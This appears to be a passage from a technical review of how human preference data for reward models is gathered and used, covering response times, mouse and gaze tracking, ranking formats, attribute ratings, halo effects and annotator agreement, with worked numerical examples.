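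ResponseRank, a method by Kaufmann and colleagues, needs only the order of response times within a group of comparisons, such as all those by one annotator. It ranks each group from fastest to slowest, and the reward model learns to predict larger gaps in score for the faster comparisons. Grouping by annotator avoids comparing a slow reader's times with a fast reader's. Every ranking ends with an artificial item with a gap of zero, which trains the model to score the chosen response in each pair above the rejected one. If a group contains only one comparison, the loss is the same as the regular Bradley–Terry loss, so developers can include pairs without a recorded time.

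In simulations, ResponseRank matched the Bradley–Terry model's accuracy with 61 to 83 percent of the data. This advantage came from the response times, since it disappeared when the researchers shuffled them. Kaufmann and colleagues also tested whether the sizes of the predicted gaps correlated with the true ones, which benchmarks such as RewardBench don't measure. This test requires knowing the true gaps, so it can be done directly only in simulations.

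The response times came from a program written to take longer on close comparisons. For language models, the researchers instead inferred the strength of a preference from how much annotators agreed, which is the same weakness the Bradley–Terry model has.

### Mouse movements and gaze

In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) had Mechanical Turk workers ask language models about topics they wanted to learn more about. While the workers read the responses, software tracked their mouse and used their webcams to estimate where they were looking. The dataset covers 59 workers and includes 695 side-by-side comparisons of two responses.

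People tended to spend longer on the response they liked and to read more of it, so a long time spent on one response suggests that the reader likes it. A long wait before choosing, however, suggests a weak preference. A system that stores only the total time per comparison can't separate these two signals.

Reward models that saw only the text predicted the workers' choices about 55 percent of the time, barely better than chance. A model that used mouse and gaze data reached 64 percent, but the researchers had picked its 50 most useful features using data that included the test examples. Without this selection, accuracy was 61 percent. Removing the mouse data reduced accuracy more than removing the gaze data, probably because people have to scroll through long responses, and their scrolling shows how far they have read.

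These figures concern which response people chose, not how strongly they preferred it. Chang and colleagues took strength into account when they trained eight small language models, using a version of DPO that gives more weight to predictions the reward model is confident about. An AI annotator then scored the models' responses from 1 to 10. Training on predictions from mouse data raised the average score by 0.35, compared with 0.12 for predictions from text. Adding gaze data reduced the gain to 0.19.

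Training on the workers' own choices raised the score by only 0.11. Imperfect predictions of people's choices are unlikely to be better training data than the choices themselves. Chang and colleagues attribute the result to confidence, because the workers' choices didn't include a measure of it and had to be used with a different loss. A graded comparison would have supplied that measure, but the study didn't include one. The researchers also asked people to judge responses from one of the models to 30 prompts. The ratings favoured mouse and gaze data over text, although the judges' scores correlated only weakly with one another.

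Mouse data costs almost nothing to collect from people who are already using a chatbot, but they produce it only by reading the responses, so each new round of training needs new readers. Chang and colleagues also warn that companies may track mouse and eye movements without consent.

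## Ranking several responses at once

An annotator comparing two long answers spends most of the time reading. A developer can get more information from that reading by showing several responses to the same prompt and asking one question about all of them. In a full ranking, the annotator orders all the responses. In a top choice, they name only the best. In grouping, they divide the responses into a better and a worse group, without ordering them within each group. In best–worst scaling, they name the best and the worst of a small set, usually four.

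Suppose an annotator would rank four medical answers A, B, C, D, from best to worst. A full ranking gives six ordered pairs. Naming only A as best and D as worst gives five of the six, all except the order of B and C.

| Format, for four answers | Possible replies | Ordered pairs | Most it can be worth, in independent two-way choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top choice | 4 | 3 | 2.0 |
| Two groups of two | 6 | 4 | 2.6 |
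| Best and worst | 12 | 5 | 3.6 |
| Full ranking | 24 | 6 | 4.6 |

The last column is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible replies. It is lower than the number of pairs because pairs from one ranking are not independent. Four answers form six pairs, and six separate choices could turn out in 64 ways, but only 24 of those form an order. If the annotator puts A above B and B above C, then A must be above C, so that pair adds no information. For nine answers, the most that InstructGPT's annotators ranked at once, the 36 pairs carry at most as much information as 18.5 independent choices. One mistake can also affect several pairs. When ranking four answers, an annotator who overlooks a wrong dose in A may get all three pairs that contain A wrong.

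### The Plackett–Luce model

The Plackett–Luce model, the usual model of rankings, treats a ranking as a series of choices in which the annotator picks the best response, then the best of those that remain, and so on. At each step, the chance of picking a response with score r is e^r divided by the sum of e^r over all the responses still available.

Suppose C scores 3 on each of accuracy, clarity and tone, and D scores 2 on each. Their totals are then 3.0 and 2.0 whatever the attribute weights. For the annotator with weights (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), A's total is 4.0 and B's is 3.6. If these totals are the scores in the model, the order A, B, C, D has the following probability.

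| Step | Still available | Pick | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D | A | 0.46 |
| 2 | B, C, D | B | 0.57 |
| 3 | C, D | C | 0.73 |

Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.19, compared with 0.04 for a random order. The loss is −ln 0.19, or about 1.65. With only two responses there is a single step, and the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model.

The model assumes that the odds of picking A over B don't depend on what else is on the list. Hsee's experiments give some reason to doubt this, since another answer with a different dose could draw attention to accuracy and change how people see A and B. The model also assumes that people rank from best to worst. If an annotator starts by discarding the worst answer, the corresponding formula gives this order a probability of 0.18 instead of 0.19, so the direction matters little here.

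### One ranking or six comparisons

A developer can train on the probability of the whole ranking, or split it into pairs and add up the Bradley–Terry losses, as Ouyang and colleagues did for InstructGPT. In the example, the six losses add up to 1.89. The six pairs still determine the order, but adding their losses treats pairs from the same judgment as if six strangers had each judged one. Ouyang and colleagues ran into this problem in practice when they shuffled the pairs from all rankings together. The reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data, so they kept the pairs from each ranking together.

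*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) compares the two methods mathematically for rankings of K responses. It assumes that annotators follow the Plackett–Luce model and that a response's score is a weighted sum of known features. Under these assumptions, both methods' estimates approach the true weights as the number of rankings grows. With many rankings, the joint method's estimates vary less around the true values, so it needs fewer rankings for the same accuracy. In simulations with three features and up to 500 rankings, the joint method had smaller errors for K = 4, and its lead was larger for K = 9.

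For limited data, Zhu and colleagues' error bound for the joint method grows with K, the number of responses ranked, while their bound for split pairs does not. They think the joint method looks worse only because the proof is loose, and the simulations support this. The theory doesn't cover annotators who choose the best response carefully but order the rest carelessly, and it is unclear which method would do better in that case.

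Accurate scores for the ranked responses don't guarantee a good model either. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four possible responses in which choosing the one with the highest estimated score gives poor results on average, however much data there is. Responses that rarely appear in the data can get high scores by chance. Longer rankings help with this only if they include the kinds of response the model will later produce.

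### Best–worst scaling against ratings

Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, asked crowdworkers how positive or negative 3,207 English words and short phrases were. Twenty workers rated each term from −4 to 4. For best–worst scaling, the researchers made 6,414 random sets of four terms, with each term appearing in eight sets. Ten workers named the most positive and the most negative term in each set. Each format produced about 64,000 answers.

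A term's best–worst score is the share of its appearances in which workers chose it as the most positive, minus the share in which they chose it as the most negative. If a term is in eight sets and ten workers judge each set, it appears 80 times. If workers choose it as most positive 40 times and most negative 8 times, it scores 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4.

To measure split-half reliability, the researchers randomly divided the answers into two halves, computed scores from each half, and correlated the two resulting rankings. The average correlation was 0.98 for best–worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings (p < 0.001). For N terms, best–worst scaling reached 0.95 with 3N answers (roughly 10,000), while ratings needed 10N (roughly 32,000).

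The difference was much larger for phrases that are hard to place on a scale. For 83 positive phrases containing a negation, such as "nothing wrong", reliability was 0.79 with best–worst scaling and 0.17 with ratings. Workers also gave a different answer in 37 percent of cases when they rated 180 of the terms a second time.

A reliable result is repeatable but may still be wrong. In this experiment, both halves of the best–worst data covered the same sets of four terms. A term that happened to appear next to very positive terms would score too low in both halves, which would raise the correlation without making the scores more accurate. This effect was probably small, because reliability hardly changed when the researchers halved the number of different sets and kept the total number of answers the same.

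A more serious problem is that some questions take more work to answer than others. A best–worst question requires annotators to read four terms and make two decisions, and Kiritchenko and Mohammad did not measure the effort. If such a question takes more than about 3.3 times as long as a rating, 3N questions take longer than 10N ratings. Han, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Baby Bear*, cite an estimate that best–worst scaling takes about 4.5 times as long as assigning a category. If the same ratio held here, the 3N questions would take as long as 13.5N ratings, so using them would add time instead of saving it.

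### Looking for a cheaper substitute

Han and colleagues used best–worst scaling as the standard for judging cheaper ways to order Amazon product reviews by how positive they were. Annotators first name the best and worst of four random reviews. Each further question shows these two reviews with two new ones. The answers sort the reviews into an upper, a middle and a lower group. Repeating the procedure within each group produces 27 ordered groups after three rounds.

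Han and colleagues then tested a seven-point scale, a slider, and a blank line on which annotators clicked. Each came in two versions, one with a single scale from negative to positive and one with separate questions about how negative and how positive the review was. Each of 100 reviews received ten ratings in each of the six formats. The team recommends the single slider as the most reliable and efficient. With that slider, agreement between annotators was 0.74 on a measure where 1 is perfect, and the ratings correlated at 0.88 with the reviewers' own star ratings. But the single seven-point scale had the same scores on both measures, so these figures support a simple scale more than a slider in particular.

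With several ratings per review, a simple scale can put the reviews in an order that agrees well with the reviewers' own star ratings. This doesn't show that ratings are as accurate as best–worst scaling, since the study used the best–worst order as its target. Product reviews are also an easy case, because their writers usually make clear whether they liked the product.

### AI annotators and the format of the reference

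*You are an expert annotator* (Bagdon, Karmalker et al., 2024) repeated the comparison with an AI annotator, GPT-3.5-turbo. The model judged how strongly tweets expressed joy, anger, fear or sadness, and the study correlated its scores with human ones.

| Question to the AI annotator | Average correlation with human scores |
|---|---|
| Rate one tweet (best of six scales) | 0.62 |
| Rate four tweets shown together (best of six scales) | 0.66 |
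| Compare two tweets | 0.77 |
| Name the most and least intense of four | 0.78 |

The result for pairs covers only 200 tweets per emotion, yet it took about six times as many judgments as best–worst scaling used for the full set. The comparison may favor best–worst scaling, which looks like the clear winner, because the human scores also came from that method. To address this, the researchers tried a second dataset, in which people had rated the emotions in 1,250 news headlines from 0 to 100. With a separate question for each emotion, ratings and best–worst scaling each came closer to the human scores on three of the six emotions. When the AI annotator judged all six emotions at once, as the human annotators had, ratings came closer on five.

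Bagdon and colleagues attribute this to the distribution of the human ratings, most of which were low because most of the headlines expressed little emotion. Ratings can reproduce this distribution, but best–worst scaling can't, because one headline in every set of four has to be the most joyful even if none is joyful. Like pairwise comparison, best–worst scaling therefore can't show whether any of the responses is good enough.

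The experiment also helps separate the effect of the question from the effect of seeing several items. On a scale from 0 to 1 without descriptions, the average correlation was below 0.2 when the AI annotator rated one tweet at a time and above 0.6 when it saw four. Some of the benefit of comparative formats may therefore come from seeing several items together, which a rating format also allows. But GPT-3.5-turbo is an old model, and people may react to context differently.

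### Comparing whole groups

Grouping can cover many more items than a ranking if people can grasp each one at a glance. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents an interface for comparing video clips of simulated robots. A program arranges the clips in a circular chart, with similar movements next to each other. The user selects two groups, moves or removes any clips that don't fit, and says which group is closer to the desired behaviour.

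Ten people with experience in reinforcement learning taught a simulated robot to move to the right, giving feedback for 21 minutes with this interface and 21 minutes with an ordinary pairwise one. The group interface produced 86.7 percent more preferences, but that count includes multiple preferences derived from a single judgment. If a user prefers a group of eight clips to a group of five, the program draws eight pairs from the two groups and records each as a preference. An earlier system recorded all 40 possible pairs, but when Kompatscher and colleagues tried this, robots often got stuck with mediocre behaviour. Judged by the task's true reward, 10.8 percent of the preferences from drawn pairs were wrong, compared with 12.8 percent of those from the pairwise interface.

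The evidence about the learned behaviour is weaker. Robots trained through the group interface earned an average reward of 1,043, compared with 648 for those trained through pairs. The group interface did better in seven of the ten sessions, but the difference was not statistically significant. In simulations of six tasks, a program standing in for the user earned 69 percent more reward with the group interface, a significant difference. However, the program also supplied more preferences, about 690 on average against 400, and it chose which groups to compare using their true rewards, which a real user can't see.

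When Kompatscher and colleagues limited every method to the same number of preferences, the group interface no longer had a significant advantage (p = 0.08). A version in which the system chose the groups did significantly worse than pairs. The simulations suggest that groups help by producing more preferences and letting users choose what to compare, but that each preference from a group is no more informative than one from a pair. Participants also found the group interface more mentally demanding. It works best with fewer than 200 clips, and the researchers doubt that it would scale to language models. People can't read eight essays side by side the way they can watch several short clips.

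### Reading, ties and cycles

None of these experiments asked people to rank long answers. Reading four 300-word answers takes about five minutes, the same as reading for two ordinary comparisons. An annotator who remembers all four can then rank them with little further effort, so ranking saves reading time. But putting four answers in order can require five comparisons. If the annotator has to reread both answers each time, the reading takes 12.5 minutes, as long as for five separate pairs. Zhu and colleagues cite advice to show people no more than seven options, and the limit for long texts may well be lower.

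A strict ranking also forces people to order answers they consider equally good. Best–worst scaling avoids this for the two middle answers, but people still have to choose between two that are tied for best. Rankings can't show inconsistency either, because someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A in separate comparisons has to contradict one of those preferences to rank all three.

Even if each person's ranking is consistent, combining the rankings can produce a cycle. If three annotators rank the answers A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is called a Condorcet cycle, and giving each answer a single score cannot reproduce it.

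### Ranked training in 2026

Training methods for language models still rely mostly on pairs of responses. Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, describe rankings as underexplored by comparison, and list ties, inconsistent AI judges and Condorcet cycles among the difficulties. To test whether training on whole rankings helps, they had five language models answer each prompt and used a reward model's scores to rank the answers. They then trained three models with DPO on pairs, and again with a version of DPO that uses the Plackett–Luce formula. Finally, they ordered the answers by their likelihood under each trained model and measured how well that order correlated with the original ranking.

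| Training | First model | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.031 | −0.043 | 0.439 |
| DPO on pairs | 0.100 | 0.042 | 0.448 |
| DPO on rankings | 0.113 | 0.047 | 0.453 |
| New method on rankings | 0.149 | 0.129 | 0.486 |

Using the ranking directly made only a small difference. Each method was trained for the same number of steps, so if each step covers the same number of examples, ranked training also uses five answers for every two used in pairwise training. The new method uses a different loss from DPO's to raise the likelihood of highly ranked answers and lower that of the answers below them. It did clearly better, but the comparison leaves out the pairwise version of this loss, so the gain can't all be attributed to the ranking.

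In one test, an AI annotator preferred text from four models trained with ranked DPO to text from the untrained models between 49 and 69 percent of the time. The new method did better on all four, but the test didn't include a model trained on pairs. The rankings came from a reward model, and Haldar and colleagues kept only those with clear gaps between neighbouring answers. Their experiments therefore didn't test close calls or human reading, both of which affect whether a ranking is worth collecting from people.

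### What an overall ranking leaves hidden

A ranking of overall quality contains more comparisons than a single choice, but not necessarily more information about the attributes. In the example, B is at least as good as C on every attribute and better on two, and C is better than D on all three. Any annotator with positive weights would therefore rank B above C and C above D. Only the position of A depends on the weights, and if A is above B, it must also be above C and D. All six pairs together therefore give no more information about the weights than the single choice between A and B did.

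Ranking four answers is more informative about how an annotator weights accuracy, clarity and tone if the answers trade off these attributes at different rates. Even then, the ranking places at most three separate constraints on the weights, one for each pair of adjacent answers, because the other comparisons follow from these. Like a single choice, a ranking also leaves out the annotator's reasons. Separate rankings for each attribute would partly supply them.

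## Judging each attribute separately

Annotators can rank several medical answers separately on accuracy, clarity and tone. Unlike a ranking of overall quality, this shows where each answer is strong. Annotators can also rate single responses or compare pairs on each attribute, or answer a checklist of yes-or-no questions.

In the running example, answer A scores 5 on accuracy, 3 on clarity and 2 on tone, answer B scores 3, 4 and 5, and answer C scores 3 on all three. The table shows what an annotator who judges the answers this way would record.

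| Form | Example question | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Rating per attribute | How accurate is this answer, from 1 to 5? | A: 5, 3, 2; B: 3, 4, 5 |
| Comparison per attribute | Which answer is more accurate, A or B? | Accuracy: A; clarity: B; tone: B |
| Ranking per attribute | Put A, B and C in order of accuracy. | Accuracy: A, then B and C tied; clarity: B, then A and C tied; tone: B, C, A |
| Checklist | Is this answer free of errors? Is it easy to follow? Is it kind? | A: yes, no, no; B: no, yes, yes |

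*HelpSteer2* (2024) is a public dataset in which annotators rated each response from 0 to 4 separately on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. It contains 10,679 prompts with two responses each, according to *Steerable Pluralism* (2025). Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) collected its predecessor, *HelpSteer*, to keep models from simply learning to prefer longer responses.

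*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) records what 1,500 participants said about the same attributes once in an opening survey and twice more for each conversation. Researchers can therefore compare people's general views with their judgments of particular conversations.

In *Safe RLHF* (2023), annotators compare the same pair of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, so a response that explains a dangerous procedure well can win on helpfulness and lose on harmlessness.

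*VisionReward* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used checklists of 61 questions for each generated image and 64 for each generated video. Annotators first rated each image on short scales, such as "very clear", "clear", "ordinary", "blurry" and "completely blurry". The researchers then turned each scale into a series of questions about whether the image is very clear, at least clear, and so on. Four questions contain the same information as one five-point rating, but each step can have its own weight. This is useful because going from completely blurry to blurry may matter more than going from clear to very clear.

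The other forms can lose the size of a difference. B leads A by three points on tone and by only one on clarity, but a comparison records both as a win for B. This can change the overall winner when the attributes are combined. For an annotator with weights of 0.45 on accuracy, 0.45 on clarity and 0.1 on tone, A wins on weighted ratings by 3.8 to 3.65, but B wins on weighted votes by 0.55 to 0.45.

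### Training on several scores

To learn from attributes, a reward model can produce several scores, one for each attribute. Wang and colleagues gave a model five outputs for the five HelpSteer2 attributes and trained it with a squared error on each. For the three attributes in the example, the loss is:

loss = (r₁ − a₁)² + (r₂ − a₂)² + (r₃ − a₃)²

Here the r's are the model's scores and the a's are the annotator's ratings. If the model predicts 4, 3 and 3 for answer A, whose ratings are 5, 3 and 2, the loss is 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. If the model were trained only on the sum of the three ratings, the loss would be zero, since both sets add up to 10. Training on separate ratings therefore corrects errors that cancel out in an overall judgment.

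The losses for the other forms follow the same pattern. Comparisons use one Bradley–Terry loss per attribute, and rankings use one Plackett–Luce loss per attribute. With a checklist, the model learns to predict the answer to each question.

*SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) combines yes-or-no answers with the Bradley–Terry loss. Annotators marked single videos as a pass or a fail on an attribute such as physical plausibility. Every pass counts as better than every fail, even if the videos come from different prompts, so ten passes and ten fails produce 100 pairs. The researchers also pair passes with each other and count each pair as a tie, which stops the model from giving a few passes extremely high scores. They don't pair fails, because one fail may be much worse than another.

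Training a language model still requires a single objective. The simplest is a weighted sum of the attribute scores, and a developer can change the weights without collecting new judgments. *Steerable Pluralism* similarly reuses the HelpSteer2 ratings, treating different combinations of attribute scores as different people's targets, and tests whether a model can adapt to them.

Safe RLHF instead trains one model to score helpfulness and another, the cost model, to score harm. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) explains, the language model then maximises helpfulness subject to a limit on harm. In practice, training maximises the following quantity:

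helpfulness − λ × harm

The multiplier λ rises while average harm is above the limit and falls while average harm is below it. If A has a helpfulness of 3 and a harm of −1, and B has a helpfulness of 4 and a harm of 1, B scores higher at λ = 0.2 (3.8 to 3.2) and A scores higher at λ = 1 (4 to 3). The developer chooses a limit rather than a weight, and a limit may be easier to justify. But a limit on the average allows many harmless responses to offset a few very harmful ones, and *High-Confidence Safety Constraints* points out that Safe RLHF offers no formal guarantee about how likely the trained model is to stay within the limit.

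A limit also requires a meaningful zero point, which comparisons alone cannot provide. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) notes that the harmlessness data includes additional information about the harmlessness of each response. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) keeps the two separate questions, asks them in every round of training, and proves that its algorithms converge.

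### When attribute rankings conflict

Without weights or a limit, a developer might prefer whichever response wins on more attributes, but this rule can lead to the kind of cycle described earlier. It does so for these three responses, X, Y and Z:

| Attribute | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | X | Y | Z |
| Clarity | Y | Z | X |
| Tone | Z | X | Y |

Response X might beat response Y on accuracy and tone, while Y beats response Z on accuracy and clarity, and Z beats X on clarity and tone. If annotators choose the response that wins on more attributes, a reward model trained equally on all three comparisons would give X, Y and Z the same score, so its scores wouldn't help choose between them.

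Weighting the votes doesn't remove the cycle unless one attribute has more than half the weight. X beats Y on accuracy and tone, Y beats Z on accuracy and clarity, and Z beats X on clarity and tone. If all three weights are below 0.5, as with (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), any two attributes together still have a majority, so the cycle remains. If accuracy has a weight of 0.6, the cycle disappears, but only because accuracy now decides every comparison by itself.

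A rule that gives each response a single total can't produce a cycle. One such rule gives 2 points for first place on an attribute, 1 for second and 0 for third. With weights of (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), X gets 1.1 points, Y 1.0 and Z 0.9. However, this rule treats every step in a ranking as equally large, so Z loses the same amount for coming last on accuracy whether it makes one small mistake or recommends a lethal dose. Adding up ratings avoids this, provided the annotators use the scale consistently.

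Xu and colleagues use a stricter rule, training on a pair only if one response is at least as good as the other on every broad attribute. This requires no weights, but it discards all three pairs among X, Y and Z, as well as the pair of medical answers A and B. The model can learn from the remaining pairs how to improve some attributes without worsening others, but not which tradeoffs are worthwhile.

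Conflicts between attributes were fairly common. When Xu and colleagues selected pairs of videos by total score alone, 1,456 of 5,270 pairs (28 percent) broke the strict rule. Training on these pairs raised a video model's overall score from 4.303 to 4.515 but lowered its score for matching the prompt from 1.733 to 1.697. Training on pairs that met the strict rule raised both scores, to 4.573 and 1.766. Both methods reduced the amount of motion in the videos, so the strict rule didn't prevent every loss. The team used its own reward model both to select the pairs and to score the results, so people might have judged the videos differently.

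### Attributes missing from the list

Any rule for combining attributes can use only the attributes on the list. HelpSteer2 has no attribute for tone, for instance, so the kindness of medical answer B could affect only its helpfulness rating. If people preferred B for its tone, a model of their preference based only on correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity would attribute it to whichever of these tends to accompany kindness. This could be verbosity, if kind answers are usually longer.

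Researchers often leave out an attribute for practical reasons. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) started from factors that people had used to justify their judgments in earlier work, and dropped those they considered too subjective, such as ease of understanding. In *Evaluating Human-LLM Alignment on Visualization Preference*, Bakshi, Wang and Shahid (2026) kept readability, precision and aesthetics for judging charts because they could reliably agree on them. This makes answers more consistent, but an attribute that people disagree about can still influence their preferences.

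In the chart study, for example, nine of the ten participants did not choose a crowded scatter plot of share prices. The tenth chose it because it was "much more informative, not missing any data". None of the three attributes directly measures how much information a chart contains.

A developer can check for missing attributes by also asking raters for an overall judgment. If the attribute scores can't predict that judgment, either an attribute is missing or the method of combining the scores is wrong. HelpSteer2's helpfulness rating can serve as the overall judgment, since its top score goes to responses that completely fit the spirit of the request. But helpfulness then overlaps with every other attribute, so including it in a weighted sum with them counts accuracy at least twice.

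### Halo effects

Even with a complete list, annotators may not be able to judge the attributes independently. A halo effect occurs when an impression of one attribute, or of the whole, influences the judgment of another. High correlations between attribute scores don't prove a halo effect, because a model that writes clearly may also make fewer mistakes. A good test changes one attribute and leaves another alone.

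Hosking and colleagues tested whether people can judge attributes separately. Crowdworkers checked responses from several language models for ten kinds of error, while a separate group rated their overall quality from 1 to 5. For some prompts, the researchers secretly substituted a response that the same model had written for a different prompt. These responses were irrelevant, but that did not make them less factual or more self-contradictory. The crowdworkers still reported more factual errors and more contradictions in them, even though the instructions asked them to judge each error separately and said that a correct but irrelevant answer should pass the factuality check.

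The halo didn't increase reports of repetition, refusals or formatting errors. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a quick impression of a response and, if the impression is bad, assume the response contains errors. This would explain why the halo affected factuality, which is much harder to check than repetition.

In a second experiment, hidden instructions made the models write with more or less confidence, or in simpler or more complex language. The researchers checked 300 responses themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table shows the share of responses with a factual error, excluding refusals.

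| Hidden instruction to the model | Found by crowdworkers | Found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Be assertive and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Use simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Use complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the assertive responses, but the researchers found nearly twice as many errors in those as in the cautious ones. A developer who trained a model on the crowdworkers' factuality judgments would therefore reward confidence. If the 300 responses were spread evenly over the five instructions, each figure in the last column covers at most 60 responses, so 24.6 and 12.5 percent could be as few as 14 and 6 errors. The researchers also knew what they were testing. But these two limitations don't easily explain why the crowdworkers reported far fewer errors overall,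 even though they had been told to check facts with Wikipedia or Google.

The same effect could reverse the order of the medical answers. If B's confident style leads an annotator with weights (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) to rate its accuracy 4 instead of 3, B's total rises from 3.6 to 4.2, above A's 4.0. Someone can check a separate accuracy rating against a medical reference, which makes the mistake easier to find but doesn't prevent it.

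Agreement between annotators doesn't reveal a halo effect either, because they may all make the same mistake. Hosking and colleagues found agreement ranging from 0.64 for factual errors to 0.94 for refusals, where 1 is perfect. They describe this range as good, even though their second experiment suggests that crowdworkers miss most factual errors.

Correlated attributes also distort estimates of how much each one matters. In the VisionReward data, every "yes" on the checklist was associated with people liking an image more, but when Xu and colleagues fitted weights to people's overall choices, some weights came out negative. If two questions nearly always have the same answer, weights of 2 and −1 fit the choices almost as well as 0.5 and 0.5. They replaced the negative weights with zero, which makes the scores more sensible but doesn't show which question mattered to people. Much of this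 correlation comes from the checklist's design rather than halo effects, since an image that is "very clear" is also at least "clear".

### Do the attributes add up?

A weighted sum also assumes that a point of clarity is worth the same in every response, which may be wrong for medical advice. With weights of (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), a clear and kind answer that recommends a lethal dose, scoring (1, 5, 5), gets 3.4. A correct answer that is badly written and cold, scoring (5, 2, 2), gets 3.2. Most people would say that good writing makes the first answer worse, because it makes readers more likely to follow the advice. A minimum score for accuracy would solve this case by ruling out the first answer.

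Hosking and colleagues tested how well a sum of this kind describes overall quality. They predicted the second group's ratings from the errors the first group had reported, assuming that each type of error lowers the rating by a fixed amount. Six of the ten types helped predict the ratings. Refusing a reasonable request lowered them most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the request had much smaller effects. The other four, including harmful content, made no difference, but each occurred in less than 1 percent of responses, so the result doesn't show that people are indifferent to harm.

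The small weight on factual errors may mean that people care less about accuracy than about getting an answer, or that they didn't notice the errors. The table above supports the second explanation. In that case, the fitted weight reflects what people notice rather than what they value, and a developer who used it to combine more careful attribute scores would still give accuracy too little weight.

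When the same person rates both the individual attributes and overall quality, the attributes appear to explain overall quality better than they do. Hosking and colleagues also collected overall ratings from the people who had checked for errors. For almost every type of error, these ratings correlated more strongly with the reported errors than did the ratings from people who had never seen the list of errors. Looking for particular errors had evidently changed what the annotators counted as quality. This may be welcome if the list contains what the developer cares about, but the overall ratings are no longer an independent check on the list.

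In the chart study, Bakshi and colleagues asked ten volunteers to rate two charts, one at a time, on the three attributes, and then choose between them side by side. The 24 pairs produced up to 240 choices with matching attribute ratings, enough for a small test of whether the ratings predict the choices. But the researchers collected the ratings only to focus people's attention, and left analyzing them for later. Even a close match would be hard to interpret, because rating the charts on those attributes first may have influenced the choices.

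### Agreement between annotators

Supporters of separate judgments often point to higher agreement. In Safe RLHF, crowdworkers agreed on 69.0 percent of helpfulness comparisons and 66.5 percent of safety comparisons, but on only 61.7 percent when they gave a single judgment covering both, as we would expect if people who agree about each attribute weigh them differently. But if agreement on one attribute is independent of agreement on the other, two annotators agree on both for only about 46 percent of pairs. Separate questions make each answer more reliable, but the developer then has to settle how to combine the answers by choosing a weight or a limit.

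The agreement reported in VisionReward looks much more impressive, at 89.29 percent for images and 89.33 percent for videos. Lian and colleagues attribute it to the simplicity of yes-or-no questions. VisionReward instead credits the specialised annotation company that trained and selected the annotators, and the written guidelines, which had more than ten examples for each judgment. The study didn't ask the same annotators to make pairwise comparisons, so its figures can't show which explanation is right.

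The way the questions were derived also raises the agreement figure. If one annotator calls an image "clear" and another calls it "ordinary", they still agree on three of the four questions about clarity. Two annotators who always chose adjacent options would therefore score 75 percent.

Chance agreement is high as well. Xu and colleagues found that most ratings fell in the middle of the scale and few at the ends. If 50 percent of images are rated "ordinary", 20 percent are one step to each side, and 5 percent are at each end, two people picking at random in these proportions would choose the same option 33.5 percent of the time. They would agree on the four derived questions 76.5 percent of the time. So some of the 89 percent agreement is probably real, but chance alone could produce most of it.

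In a more direct comparison by Lian and colleagues, five annotators labelled a set of videos both by marking each one as pass or fail and by comparing two at a time. They agreed 77.3 percent of the time on pass or fail and 54.7 percent on comparisons. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.49 for pass or fail and 0.35 for comparisons. These figures imply that chance alone would produce about 55 percent agreement for pass or fail and 30 percent for comparisons, so the raw percentages exaggerate the difference. The remaining advantage is still substantial and supports asking a simple question about one video at a time, but it doesn't show that a comparison on one attribute would be more reliable than an overall comparison.

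Simple answers can also be too coarse. Two videos with the same checklist answers get the same score, even if they look very different. When Lian and colleagues tested how well VisionReward judged whether videos matched their prompts, its scores often fell on only a few values. Its accuracy on this task was 31 percent for videos from the sources used for training and 22 percent for those from other generators. The test labels followed the team's own pass-or-fail standard, which VisionReward had not been trained on, so some of the errors may reflect a difference in standards.

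### Did separate judgments improve the models?

Wang and colleagues provide the cleanest comparison for text. They trained one reward model on helpfulness ratings and another on all five HelpSteer2 attributes, using the same responses and the same kind of loss, and tested both on RewardBench.

| Training | Overall | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five attributes | 92.4 | 95.0 | 85.5 | 94.0 | 95.1 |
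| Helpfulness only | 93.0 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |

The extra attributes didn't help overall, though they helped slightly on hard chat. These differences are small enough that another training run might change them. Wang and colleagues note that the helpfulness model also avoids conflicts between attributes and needs no weights to produce a single score.

This result is about training on attribute scores and doesn't show whether collecting them helps. The annotators rated all five attributes in both cases, and thinking about correctness and coherence may have improved their helpfulness ratings. A stricter test would compare these ratings with those of annotators asked only about helpfulness. RewardBench also checks just one overall verdict per pair, so it doesn't measure whether a model can be adjusted for people who weight the attributes differently.

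Xu and colleagues compared VisionReward with other reward models on four sets of human choices. It predicted people's choices between six-second videos with 72.1 percent accuracy, excluding ties, against 62.5 percent for the next best model. On a set with shorter videos and an older set of images, a model that gives only an overall score did slightly better. The models also differed in architecture and training data, so the checklist may not be responsible for VisionReward's lead on the six-second videos. The weighted sum is easy to inspect, but the answers that go into it are often wrong. In a separate test, VisionReward answered 79 to 84 percent of the questions about images correctly and 65 to 75 percent of those about videos.

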